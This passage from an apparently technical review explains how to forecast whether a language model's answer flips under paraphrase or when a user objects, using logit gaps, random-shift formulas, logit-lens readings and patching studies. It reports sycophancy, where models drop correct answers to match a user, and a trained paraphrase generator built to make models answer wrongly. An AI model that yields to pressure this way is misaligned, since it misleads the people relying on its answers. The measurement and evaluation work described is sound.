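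Developers can also deliberately widen the gap between a model's top two logits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned a small model with a penalty whenever this gap was too small. Batch size changed 128 tokens, compared with 197 after ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy on GSM8K was 33.1% rather than 35.9%. The smallest gaps grew while the largest shrank, and a similar model trained on encyclopaedia text showed little improvement on mathematics or code. Gaps measured before fine-tuning, or on a different kind of task, are therefore a poor basis for a temperature forecast.

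## Forecasting the effect of paraphrase

No formula predicts how a paraphrase will change the logits, whereas a new temperature rescales them by a known factor. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how far a typical paraphrase moves the gap between the competing answers and compare that with the size of the gap. The forecasts below are for the top-scoring answer and ignore sampling randomness.

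### A simple model of random shifts

The simplest model treats each paraphrase as a random shift. Suppose A leads B by g, and paraphrases move the gap towards B by m on average, with a standard deviation of s. If the shifts follow a bell curve,

P(flip from A to B) = Φ((m − g) / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This is an idealisation, since nothing in a transformer guarantees random or bell-shaped shifts.

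| Gap g | Average shift m | Standard deviation s | Probability of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.8 | below 0.001 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.27 |

With more than two options, the forecaster has to compare the gap with the push separately for each rival answer, as in the flip condition of *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a study of rounding errors. In the four-option example, C trails by 3.0, so nearly all flips should go to B.

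The values of m and s must be estimated from trial paraphrases. Suppose five paraphrases of the question give gaps of 2.0, 1.4, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. None of them changes the answer, but the average shift towards B (m) is 0.1 and the standard deviation (s) is 0.79, so the forecast probability that a sixth paraphrase will flip the answer is 13%. Five values are too few for a precise forecast. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 2.3, which corresponds to flip probabilities from 3% to 35%.

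Pooling many questions improves the estimate of how much the shifts caused by paraphrasing vary. One paraphrase for each of 200 questions gives 200 shifts, each measured towards that question's own runner-up, which is enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 10%. This assumes that paraphrases cause shifts of similar size on every question.

The shift may also depend on the original gap. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added irrelevant text to questions for models that process both images and text, and found that the new gap was roughly a × (old gap) + b. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.4, a lead of 1.0 shrinks to 0.4, and any lead below 0.5 flips. A forecaster can fit such a line to the trial questions and treat the scatter around it as the random part. For paraphrases, a is likely to be below 1, because part of a large lead comes from wording that happened to favour the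 answer.

The trial paraphrases must differ from those used to test the forecast. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), a study of image classifiers, proves that the top class can change only if its original logit lead is at most √2 times the length of the vector of logit changes. A lead of 1.0 therefore survives any change shorter than about 0.71. Checking this rule on the pair of inputs that supplied the logit changes is uninformative, because the rule holds there by arithmetic.

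### A first-order bound on the shift

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for a mathematical limit on how far a paraphrase can move a token's log-probability. Let h₀ and h₁ be a layer's vectors for two wordings of a prompt. If the vectors are close together, then for a token y

log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log p(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient, ∇log p, lists how quickly the log-probability changes with each number in the vector. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so, approximately,

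|change in log p(y)| ≤ ‖∇log p(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the gradient has length 0.05 and the vectors are 4 apart, the log-probability can change by at most about 0.2. The forecaster can bound the change in the gap in the same way, using the gradient of the gap. A bound below 1.0 would rule out a flip from A to B in the example, as far as the approximation holds.

In practice the bound is too loose to forecast the effect of a paraphrase. Liu and Chu tested 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters on 12 prompt templates, which are the fixed wordings that surround a question. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the vectors for two wordings grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, and the bound grew with it. At such distances the approximation is doubtful, because it ignores terms that grow with the square of the distance. The log-probability also moves by the full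 bound only if the change in the vector points exactly along the gradient. Two random directions in 3,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a change of the same length in an unrelated direction would move the log-probability by about a fiftieth of the bound.

Within each model family, models with a higher average bound tended to be more sensitive to prompts, as judged by an existing measure. The bound may therefore help to compare models, even though it gives little information about a single question.

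Liu and Chu also measured how much of the variation in the next token's logit came from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more in all but two models. This is a good reason to estimate the average shift separately for each template, but it doesn't show that templates cause many flips. If a template raises the logits of A, B, C and D by 2.0 each, the gaps between them stay the same, so the same option still ranks first.

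Distance between vectors is a poor guide to whether an answer will flip. In one of the models, typing errors moved the vectors more than paraphrases did. But *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), which compared the answers of four other models on six datasets, reports slightly lower average consistency under paraphrase (0.913) than under spelling errors (0.927). Average consistency was 0.407 when the order of the options changed, so a standard deviation estimated from paraphrases would be far too small for reordered options.

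### Layer readings of paraphrase failures

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead another model to a wrong answer. They tested the paraphrases on factual questions that the other model had answered correctly in the original wording. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, a single paraphrase made GPT-5 answer wrongly on 8.3% of questions, and at least one of five paraphrases did so on 17.6%. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 37.3% and 81.5%.

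If each paraphrase had the same 8.3% chance of success on every question, at least one of five would succeed on 35% of the questions. GPT-5's failures were therefore concentrated on certain questions, as the random-shift model predicts if some answers have much smaller leads than others.

These rates overstate the effect of ordinary paraphrases, because the generator learned to find failures. They also leave out rewordings that correct a mistake. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that answers flipped both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and attributed the net effect to how well the original phrasing matched the model's training text.

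Yu, Wu and colleagues applied the logit lens to a few of the failures in Qwen2.5-3B to see where the wrong answer takes over. At each layer, they measured the gap between the readings for the first tokens of the right and wrong answers. In one case the right answer was "Greek", but the model answered "film" to one paraphrase and "English" to another. The readings for the original and paraphrased questions were similar in the early and middle layers. In the late layers, they moved towards "Greek" for the original question and towards the wrong answers for the paraphrases.

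Yu, Wu and colleagues present these readings as diagnostic evidence, not as proof of a cause. They chose "film" as the rival because the model gave that answer after the paraphrase, so "film" had to be ahead by the end. Only how late the readings separate is informative, and a few selected cases can't show that this is typical. If it is, a forecast from the middle layers would miss these flips, because the two wordings still produce similar readings there.

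### When the same reading leads to different answers

Even a reading taken two layers before the end can fail to predict the model's answer. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked Llama-3.2-3B how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Five phrasings of the question produced the answers 14, 10, 8, 10 and 8. Under two of the phrasings, the logit lens showed 10 as the leading count on entry to layer 26 of 28, but the model answered 10 to one and 14 to the other. Under a third, the lens showed 8 both before and after layer 26, but the model answered 10.

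Under two of the phrasings, 10 was in the lead when the computation reached the multi-layer perceptron in layer 26, which pushed towards 14 both times. The push was 1.75 where the model answered 14 and 1.06 where it answered 10. A small lead for 10 could survive the weaker push but not the stronger one. That would fit the gap-and-push account, but Venkatesh does not report the leads.

Changing the format had a much larger effect. When commas instead of spaces separated the words, the same module pushed towards 10 by 4.13, and the model counted correctly. If we estimated the standard deviation from ordinary rewordings, a swing of almost 6 would look practically impossible. The experiment covers one small model and one question, but it shows that a wording can switch a specific computation on or off, and a bell curve describes such jumps poorly.

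Comparing the internal vectors of two prompts isn't enough to forecast the effect of a paraphrase, because similar vectors can produce different predictions. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as a river bank and a bank that holds money. In three models with up to 32 billion parameters, the word's two vectors differed most in direction in the middle layers and became more alike again in the late ones, but the predictions for the next word differed most at the end. Copying late-layer vectors from one sentence into the other made the predictions follow the copied vector, so the small remaining differences between the vectors did affect the predictions.

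These sentence pairs differ in meaning, so they are not paraphrases, but the same geometry applies to paraphrases. Two vectors can be nearly parallel and still differ enough along the direction that separates A from B to change the answer.

### Shifts with a predictable direction

Some rewordings favour a particular answer on nearly every question, and averaging them with other paraphrases would hide this. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. The order of the two names had a stronger effect on the answers than the fame of each item or the words usually found near it. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. A forecast therefore needs a separate average shift for paraphrases that swap the two names.

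A single rewording can also shift most answers in the same direction. One test in *AfriSyCo* (2026) used prompts in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana, that endorsed a particular answer. Qwen3-8B chose the endorsed answer in 70.8% of 48 cases under the original wording and in 4.2% under a paraphrase. With m set to zero, the random-shift model would forecast some flips in each direction, but nearly all the flips here were away from the endorsed answer.

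### Answers that are stable over runs but not over wordings

Repeating a prompt does not measure sensitivity to its wording. At temperature 0, a model whose A leads by only 0.1 will give A every time, apart from rounding effects. If the lead varies across paraphrases with a standard deviation of 0.8, a paraphrase would flip that answer 45% of the time. At temperature 1, repetition is more informative, but only weakly so, because a model that gives A 74% of the time will still produce ten As in a row about once in 20 attempts.

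In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each select genes from a fixed table of statistical results, with ten runs per prompt. Repeated runs of the same prompt gave nearly identical selections. Riasat then compared two wordings of a request for the top 20 genes, dividing the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 1.00 for Claude, 0.74 for GPT-5.2 and 0.08 for Gemini. For two lists of 20, that means 17 shared genes for GPT-5.2 and 3 for Gemini.

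Riasat acknowledges that one wording stresses statistical significance and the other the size of the effect. Some of the change may therefore be a reasonable response to a different request. The example is still a reason not to treat ten identical answers as evidence that the wording doesn't matter.

### Whether the gap predicts paraphrase flips

Few studies have tested such forecasts directly. *ProSA* (2024) reported that models were less sensitive to the prompt on questions where they were more confident, but this is a general association, not a forecast of how a model will respond to new wordings.

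The closest test uses spelling changes. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, removed accents and apostrophes from French questions or added typing errors, and tested six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They sorted the questions each model had answered correctly by the difference in probability between its top two answers. The quarter of questions with the smallest differences contained between 63% and 97% of the flips to a wrong answer, depending on the model and the number of edits, compared with the 25% expected if the difference were irrelevant.

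For Qwen3-14B with the heavier edits, the published counts imply that about 11% of the answers in the quarter with the smallest leads flipped, compared with less than 1% of the rest. A small lead was thus a good sign of risk, but almost nine in ten of these answers didn't flip, so a forecaster should give them a moderate probability of flipping rather than predict that they will.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested the random-shift formula on compression, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, rather than on paraphrase. Its main tests used reward models, which score the quality of replies, so the gap was the difference between two replies' scores. It estimated the standard deviation from the changes in scores, without fitting it to the flips. Across 30 combinations of model and compression method, 89% to 100% of flips occurred where the gap was less than two standard deviations,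 and the formula somewhat overestimated the number of flips.

The formula did worse for language models that acted as judges of replies. It predicted too few flips in two of six settings. In the worst setting, it predicted 23.6% and the actual rate was 37.6%, because answers flipped even at gaps of three to five standard deviations. Very large shifts were more common than a bell curve predicts, and the counting example suggests that the same may be true of changes in wording. Using the observed shifts directly is therefore safer, because it doesn't assume a bell curve. If 12 of 200 trial shifts exceed 1.0, the estimated flip probability for a gap of 1.0 is 6%.

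For written answers, the forecast should also be compared with one based on reply length alone. *Exact on Paper* (2026) studied flips caused by changes to the software that runs a model. Small leads of the top token over the second along a reply predicted the flips with an AUROC of 0.89, but reply length alone reached 0.88. Longer replies contain more near-ties, so the leads added little.

Internal readings have even less direct support. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal vectors to the output scores improved AUROC by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model, but the task was to detect wrong multiple-choice answers, not to forecast flips.

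A reading may also fail when the question is paraphrased. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fitted an "honesty" direction to the internal vectors of five models. The direction's AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions and 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. None of these studies reports an AUROC for using the gap or an internal reading to predict which held-out questions will get a different answer when paraphrased.

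### A procedure for paraphrase forecasts

About 200 trial questions with one paraphrase each are enough for a first estimate of the average shift and its standard deviation. Each kind of change, such as a new template or a synonym, needs its own set of trials. For a single important question, 20 paraphrases are much better than five. If no paraphrase changes the answer, the upper limit on the true flip rate at 95% confidence is 45% with five paraphrases and 14% with 20.

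The paraphrases should change only the question. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) keeps the answer options word for word and has a model from a different family write the paraphrases, so that the tested model isn't tested on text in its own style. A second model can reject any paraphrase that adds a condition or changes a name, number or relationship.

People should also check a sample of the paraphrases. On one dataset, the automatic judge used by Yu, Wu and colleagues accepted 87% of the paraphrases, while human annotators accepted 83% of a smaller sample. GPT-5's failure rate on that dataset with one paraphrase was 6.2%. If the judge wrongly accepted even a few per cent of the paraphrases, changes in meaning could explain much of that rate.

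For every pair of wordings, it is useful to record:

- the gap and the runner-up under both wordings, including pairs where the answer stays the same;
- whether the answer changed, and whether it went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, as *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) does;
- the kind of change and the length of the reply;
- the result of asking the original wording again.

The gaps matter because counting flips alone can miss a large effect. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), models chose which of two patients should receive treatment and were then given another fact about the patients. The fact that one patient was a caregiver moved DeepSeek V4 Flash's probabilities more than any other fact moved any model's. But it changed only 19% of the choices, because that patient often started with a much lower probability than the other.

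Asking the original wording again separates the effect of the paraphrase from ordinary randomness. Ok and colleagues found that reordering the options changed a closed model's answers about as often as repeating the same order did. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, measure the two separately by counting distinct answers over five runs of one prompt and over five paraphrases. If a model's logits are unavailable, the forecaster has to estimate the gap from repeated runs, with enough runs of each wording to tell a shift from sampling noise.

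## Forecasting whether a model gives way when a user disagrees

A user who disagrees pushes the model towards a particular answer, or at least away from the one it gave, whereas a paraphrase can shift the scores either way. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model abandons a right answer because the user favours a wrong one. How well the gap forecasts sycophancy depends largely on whether the user gives their view before or after the model has answered.

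### Opinions stated before the answer

Yao and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of gap and push. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some were base models. Others had been trained to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning), and some of these had also been trained towards replies that people prefer (preference optimisation). The researchers took questions from four multiple-choice datasets and placed one of 40 suggestions before each question, such as "I think the answer is B" or a similar claim from a professor or a stranger.

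The analysis covered the questions each model answered correctly without a suggestion, sorted into five equal groups by how far the right answer's score led that of the wrong answer the user suggested. When the user simply stated an opinion, the average shift in a model's scores varied by at most a factor of two or three between groups, while the lead grew several-fold. The size of the lead therefore largely determined which answers flipped. Post-trained models adopted the user's answer on 12% to 52% of the questions overall, but on only a few per cent of those with the largest leads. The letters the models wrote almost always matched the scores, so their written answers changed too.

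The random-shift formula for paraphrases also applies here, but with an average shift well above zero. Suppose that, on trial questions, a user's opinion shifts the model towards the named answer by 3.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. An answer that leads by 1.0 then has a 91% chance of flipping, compared with 50% for a lead of 3.0 and 9% for a lead of 5.0.

The trials must use the same model and wording as the forecast. Mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, which means much of the endorsement's effect came from the letter appearing at all. In three families, post-training raised the effect of a professor's or the user's opinion to between 2 and 4 logits above that of a mention. In the Llama-3.1 models, this gap stayed about the same as in the base model. Model size mattered little, as the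 user's opinion moved Llama-3.1 by 2 to 4 logits at both 8 and 70 billion parameters.

The top answer's lead over the runner-up also depends on the format. Mistral Instruct's typical lead was about 5 to 8 in plain text and 14 to 16 in the chat format, so a forecaster who measured it in plain text would overestimate how often the model changes its answer in a chat. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20, and this alone can make a model change its answer less often.

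### Objections after the answer

A large lead protects an answer much less once a conversation has begun. Yao and colleagues let the models answer first and then sent one of two objections. The first, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", gave neither a reason nor an alternative. The released models abandoned more than half of their right answers where the lead was small, and 6% to 52% in the group with the largest leads. The size of the lead therefore still helped predict which answers they would abandon. Base models mostly kept their answers.

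The second objection, "I think the answer is B", named a wrong option, and post-trained models switched to that option on 61% to 100% of the questions. The table shows how often the models switched when their lead was in the largest fifth.

| Model | Switched to the named option |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2, all post-trained versions | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct, Mistral Instruct | nearly all |
| Tülu-3, depending on training stage | a third to three quarters |
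| Llama-3.1 base | about half |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | about a quarter |
| Mistral base | almost none |

Qwen2.5 Instruct is the exception among the released models. It changed nearly all of its weakly held answers but only about a quarter of its firmest ones, so its gap still helped forecast which answers would change. The gap was useless for OLMo-2, which changed every answer in the firmest group.

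Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because real evidence should overturn weakly held answers more often than firmly held ones. The size of the leads supports their view, because the user's sentence would have to count as evidence of more than a million to one to justify overturning a lead of 14. But a flip rate near 100% doesn't prove that the lead has stopped mattering. If the objection pushed against every answer by 20, it would flip all those with a lead below 20, even if each lead still counted in full. Measuring the push after the objection would show whether this happens. A uniformly large push cannot explain the results for Llama-3.1 base, which gave up about half of its answers whatever their lead.

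The SycEval benchmark had suggested the opposite, that models give way more often when the objection comes before the answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found a flaw in this comparison. In the two mildest of SycEval's four versions, only the early objection named an alternative answer. Naming an alternative raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both objections named one, models gave way more often when the objection came after the answer in three of five comparisons, by 14 to 33 points. The other two both used Qwen3-4B, which gave way 20 points more often to the early objection in one and showed no clear difference in the other.

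### Advice with a stated reliability

The gap can still forecast whether the model changes its answer after an objection that names an alternative, at least when the model can't see its earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change...*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B two possible latitudes for a city and asked it to choose. They then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the same option or the other one. (The second model did not exist.) In half the conditions, they hid Gemma's first answer by replacing it with "xx".

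Someone who trusted both their own confidence and the stated accuracy would switch whenever the accuracy was higher than their confidence. Gemma switched far more readily than that. The table gives the confidence at which Gemma, with its first answer hidden, switched half the time.

| Stated accuracy of the advice | Confidence at which switching is rational | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time | Equivalent gap in logits |
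|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 8.1 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 10.5 |

Kumaran and colleagues divided Gemma's logits by 3.3 before computing its confidence, which brought the confidence into line with its accuracy. The last column reverses this step: gap = 3.3 × log(confidence / (1 − confidence)).

Below each threshold Gemma nearly always switched, and above it the switching rate dropped steeply. A nearly constant push would have this effect, because it would flip only the answers whose lead was smaller than the push. In the first row, the advice overturned most answers in which Gemma had less than 77% confidence, even though advice that is right half the time carries no information on a question with two options. Across all stated accuracies, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence by about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. Supporting advice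 had almost exactly the justified effect.

Gemma was much less likely to change its answer when it could see that answer. Given opposing advice, it changed 85.0% of its answers when they were hidden and 39.2% when they were visible. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the rates were 32.5% and 13.1%. The difference disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, so Gemma was not simply repeating whatever answer was in the conversation. The gap between candidate answers measured on the original question does not include this effect.

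The models in Yao and colleagues' second experiment could also see their own answers, yet most gave them up more often than Gemma did. There, the objection came from the user instead of another model, and the user did not mention accuracy. Neither study shows which of these differences matters.

Kumaran and colleagues also fitted a regression to Gemma's answers on four-option factual questions, with its initial confidence, the advice and whether its first answer was visible as predictors. The same regression closely matched Gemma's behaviour on mathematics problems. This is good evidence that such forecasts can work across subjects, although both tests used the same model and the same form of advice.

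### Ranking the answers most likely to change

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested how well forecasts made before a user objects rank individual answers by how likely the model is to change them. The model first chose an answer letter without writing any reasoning. The user then replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model could respond freely, up to a fixed length, before Lee read its final letter. For answers that were initially right, Lee compared forecasts based on the probability of the chosen letter with forecasts that also used a probe on the model's internal vectors.

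| Model and reply limit | AUROC, confidence alone | AUROC, confidence and probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 96 tokens | 0.747 | 0.804 |
| Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | 0.797 | 0.841 |
| OLMo-2 7B, 256 tokens | 0.754 | 0.806 |
| OLMo-2 7B, 1,024 tokens | 0.777 | about 0.76 |

Confidence alone predicts fairly well whether a model will give way, and adding the probe improved the forecast by 0.04 to 0.06 in three of the four tests. The last test included only 58 abandoned answers, which may have been too few to train the probe. On its own, the probe was never significantly better than confidence.

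Even with the longer limit, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given a probability of at least 90%, and OLMo-2 7B abandoned 12.8%. These failures look worse than they are because a probability of 90% guarantees a lead of only log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, which is small for a post-trained model. The cut-off groups leads of 2.2 with leads of 12, so it doesn't show how often the answers with the largest leads changed.

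When a model doesn't reveal its scores, repeated sampling can replace the gap between them. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Huang and Zhang asked 11 commercial models whether the narrator had acted wrongly in each of 240 short moral stories. They drew 21 answers per story to see how divided each model was, then measured how much more often the model changed its answer when the prompt included a user's objection than when the same prompt left it out. Across the ten models in their main analysis, the effect of a fairly confident opposing opinion was about 40 percentage points larger on stories that divided the model than on those where all 21 answers agreed.

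The unanimous stories accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on its ten most divided stories and 17.5 points on the unanimous ones. If 200 stories were unanimous, about 35 of their answers would change, compared with 9 from the ten divided stories, so a forecaster who checked only the divided answers would miss most of the changes. Some of the unanimous answers may have had modest leads, because even when all 21 draws agree, the other answer could have a probability of up to 13%, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.9.

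### When giving way improves accuracy

An objection can also lead a model to correct a wrong answer. To weigh the two effects, let a be the model's accuracy before the objection, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. Lee gives the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − a)c − ak

so the objection helps if a is below the break-even accuracy, c / (c + k).

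| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned (k) | Wrong answers corrected (c) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
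| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, the longer reply limit raised the break-even accuracy from 59% to 76%. The model's initial accuracy was about 66%, so the objection slightly lowered accuracy with short replies and raised it with long ones. OLMo-2 7B's initial accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, was 76.6%, just above its break-even accuracy of 74.2%. The resulting loss of accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

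The rule that Lee says predicts the net effect is an accounting identity, so it holds for any set of results. It becomes a forecast only if c and k are measured on other questions, and those rates may not transfer. With Qwen3-4B's long-reply rates from MMLU, the rule forecasts a loss of 5.6 points on ARC-Challenge, where the model's initial accuracy was 85.9%. Accuracy actually rose by 3.9 points, because the model abandoned far fewer right answers on these easier questions.

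Longer replies help because they give the model time to work out the answer. The model first chose a letter immediately, so its reply to the objection may be its first attempt to reason through the question. A short limit cuts off that reasoning, and the model must choose a letter from unfinished work. With a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 46.7% of its wrong answers when it finished its reply and 19.3% when the limit cut it off. Easier questions probably need shorter replies, which could explain part of this difference. The comparison between limits is stronger evidence because it uses the same questions.

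But Lee did not test a neutral request to think again that gave the model the same room to reason. The gain may therefore come only from the reasoning that the objection prompts. An objection may help much less if the model has already reasoned before its first answer.

Reasoning is also less useful for recalling facts. In *Not One Belief* (2026), Tran asked models short factual questions and separated the user's objection from any answer the user supplied. Only telling a model that its answer was wrong made right answers unstable but corrected few wrong ones. In 81 cases where Qwen2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again, asking up to the fifth turn corrected two, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%. The models answered in a short phrase, so these results don't show what they could recall with more room to reason.

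Suppressing sycophancy can also make a model correct fewer of its mistakes. Lee steered Qwen3-4B at layer 18 towards keeping its answers. When the model had to answer without reasoning, this lowered the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also lowered the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Its accuracy did not change.

### Whether late layers override the right answer

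The evidence for one popular explanation of sycophancy is weaker than it sounds. In this explanation, the model computes the right answer, and its late layers then replace it with the user's. If that is what happens, a lens might show the right answer ahead of the user's in the middle layers.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) placed a wrong opinion before MMLU questions and applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B. Neither the right answer nor the user's answer had a clear advantage in the first ten layers. The right answer pulled ahead from about layers 16 to 19 when the opinion was absent. When it was present, the right answer never gained a strong lead, and the user's answer became dominant at about layer 19 of 32. The result is therefore better evidence that the opinion prevents the right answer from taking the lead than that late layers overturn that lead.

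Their measure also hides how large the gaps between options were. At every layer, it rescales the logits so that the top option scores 1 and the bottom option 0. Logits of 4, 3, 1 and 0 give the same scores as 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 and 0, so a negligible lead in an early layer can look as large as a decisive one in the final layer.

Wang and colleagues then used activation patching to test for causation. Copying vectors from the plain run made the model agree with the user less often, and copying in the other direction made it agree more often. But they patched Llama at layer 32, its last layer, where a patch would work regardless of which layer the opinion first affected.

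In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test on questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly alone but incorrectly after a user's opinion. At each layer, they copied the vector at the answer slot from the run without the opinion into the run with it and checked whether this restored the correct answer. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options, which changes the correct letter without adding an opinion.

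In the control, copying began to affect the answer at layer 17, where the logit lens also first showed a clear winner. In the run with the opinion, copying began to affect it at about layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the answer slot before the model retrieved an answer, in a form the lens could not decode. Disabling a few early attention heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on the plain questions. In Mistral and Gemma models, more heads shared this role.

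These heads seem to respond to the user's preferred answer, however the user expresses it. Chen and colleagues compared the ten early heads with the largest effects across several tests. Eight of the ten were the same when the model answered without options, when the user objected in a second turn, and when the user described the preferred answer without naming it.

Only four of the ten heads were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer. Several of the other heads in this case carried information about the original right answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that they suppress it. The patching shows that these heads contribute to the change, but the evidence for suppression is less direct because it relies on what a probe can read from them. If this conclusion is correct, finding the right answer in a model's internal vectors after an objection does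 not indicate that the model will keep it.

These findings limit what layer readings can add to a forecast. The lens showed no early lead for the right answer, and it did not reveal the user's opinion until that opinion affected the scores. Named and unnamed objections also work partly through different attention heads, so a forecast for one may fail for the other.

### How the test changes the result

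Huang and Zhang found that how sycophantic a model looked under one kind of objection, relative to other models, did not predict how it ranked under another. They tested opinions, which asserted the opposite answer, and disputes, which challenged the model's answer without proposing one. Model rankings had an average correlation of 0.82 across different opinions and 0.88 across different polite disputes, but −0.01 between the two kinds. A fairly confident opinion changed GPT-5 mini's answers 38.1 points more often than the control did, while a mild dispute changed them 4.7 points more often. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the effects were 13.1 and 21.7 points.

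The forecast also depends on which answer is already in the conversation. Suppose the model in the four-option example samples B, which happens about a quarter of the time. B trails A by 1.0, so the gap for the answer it gave is −1.0. If the user then objects and the model switches to A, it may only be returning to its usual answer. Huang and Zhang tested this by replacing a model's usual answer with one it rarely gave. In nine of ten models, an opposing opinion then changed the answer 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points more often than the control did. Because the wording of the user's line made little difference, they concluded that most of this effect came from models returning to their usual answers.

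The way researchers collect the second answer can matter even more. When Lee made OLMo-2 7B answer immediately after the objection by starting its reply with "The answer is (", the model never changed its answer. When it had up to 1,024 tokens to reply, it changed 19.7% of its correct answers on the same kind of question. Yao and colleagues asked for a single letter and found that the released OLMo-2 model changed more than half of its weakly held answers after the same objection. Lee used a compressed version of the model and a different prompt, so the way the answers were collected may not fully explain the difference between the two studies.

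Huang and Zhang found that, under pressure, several models became more likely to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the question. Someone who asks only "Was the action wrong?" could mistake this bias for a change of moral judgement. Also asking "Was the action acceptable?" and averaging the results removes much of the bias.

The position of a formatting instruction can affect how often a model gives way. Gupta and colleagues took the instruction to answer with only a letter out of the user's objection and put it in the original question, with slightly different wording. On the same 36 questions, this made Qwen2.5-3B give way 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. They drew 20 replies per question because greedy decoding can hide a change that appears in only a minority of replies.

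### What to measure before forecasting

The first step is to run trial questions with the exact objection, format and reply length of the intended use, and sort them into groups by gap. With 200 questions in five equal groups, the standard error of a group's flip rate is at most 8 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a pattern like Qwen2.5 Instruct's from one like OLMo-2's. If the flip rate falls as the gap grows, a new question's forecast can be the rate of its group. If the rate is about the same in every group, the overall rate is the better forecast.

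Several other measurements are needed to interpret the flips:

- The same conversation without the objection shows how often the answer changes anyway. Replacing the objection with a neutral request to reconsider shows how much of the effect comes from extra reasoning.
- Right and wrong initial answers need separate counts. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) also separates the kinds of feedback: its two measures are how often a model abandons a right answer without new information, and how often it corrects a wrong one after receiving relevant evidence.
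- The final answer must be recorded separately from any apology. OLMo-2 7B opened about 80% of its long replies on MMLU by conceding to the user, but changed far fewer answers.
- Confidence after the objection is no substitute for the original gap. Tran found that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the conversation continued even when its accuracy did not, while the probability of its written answers often rose.

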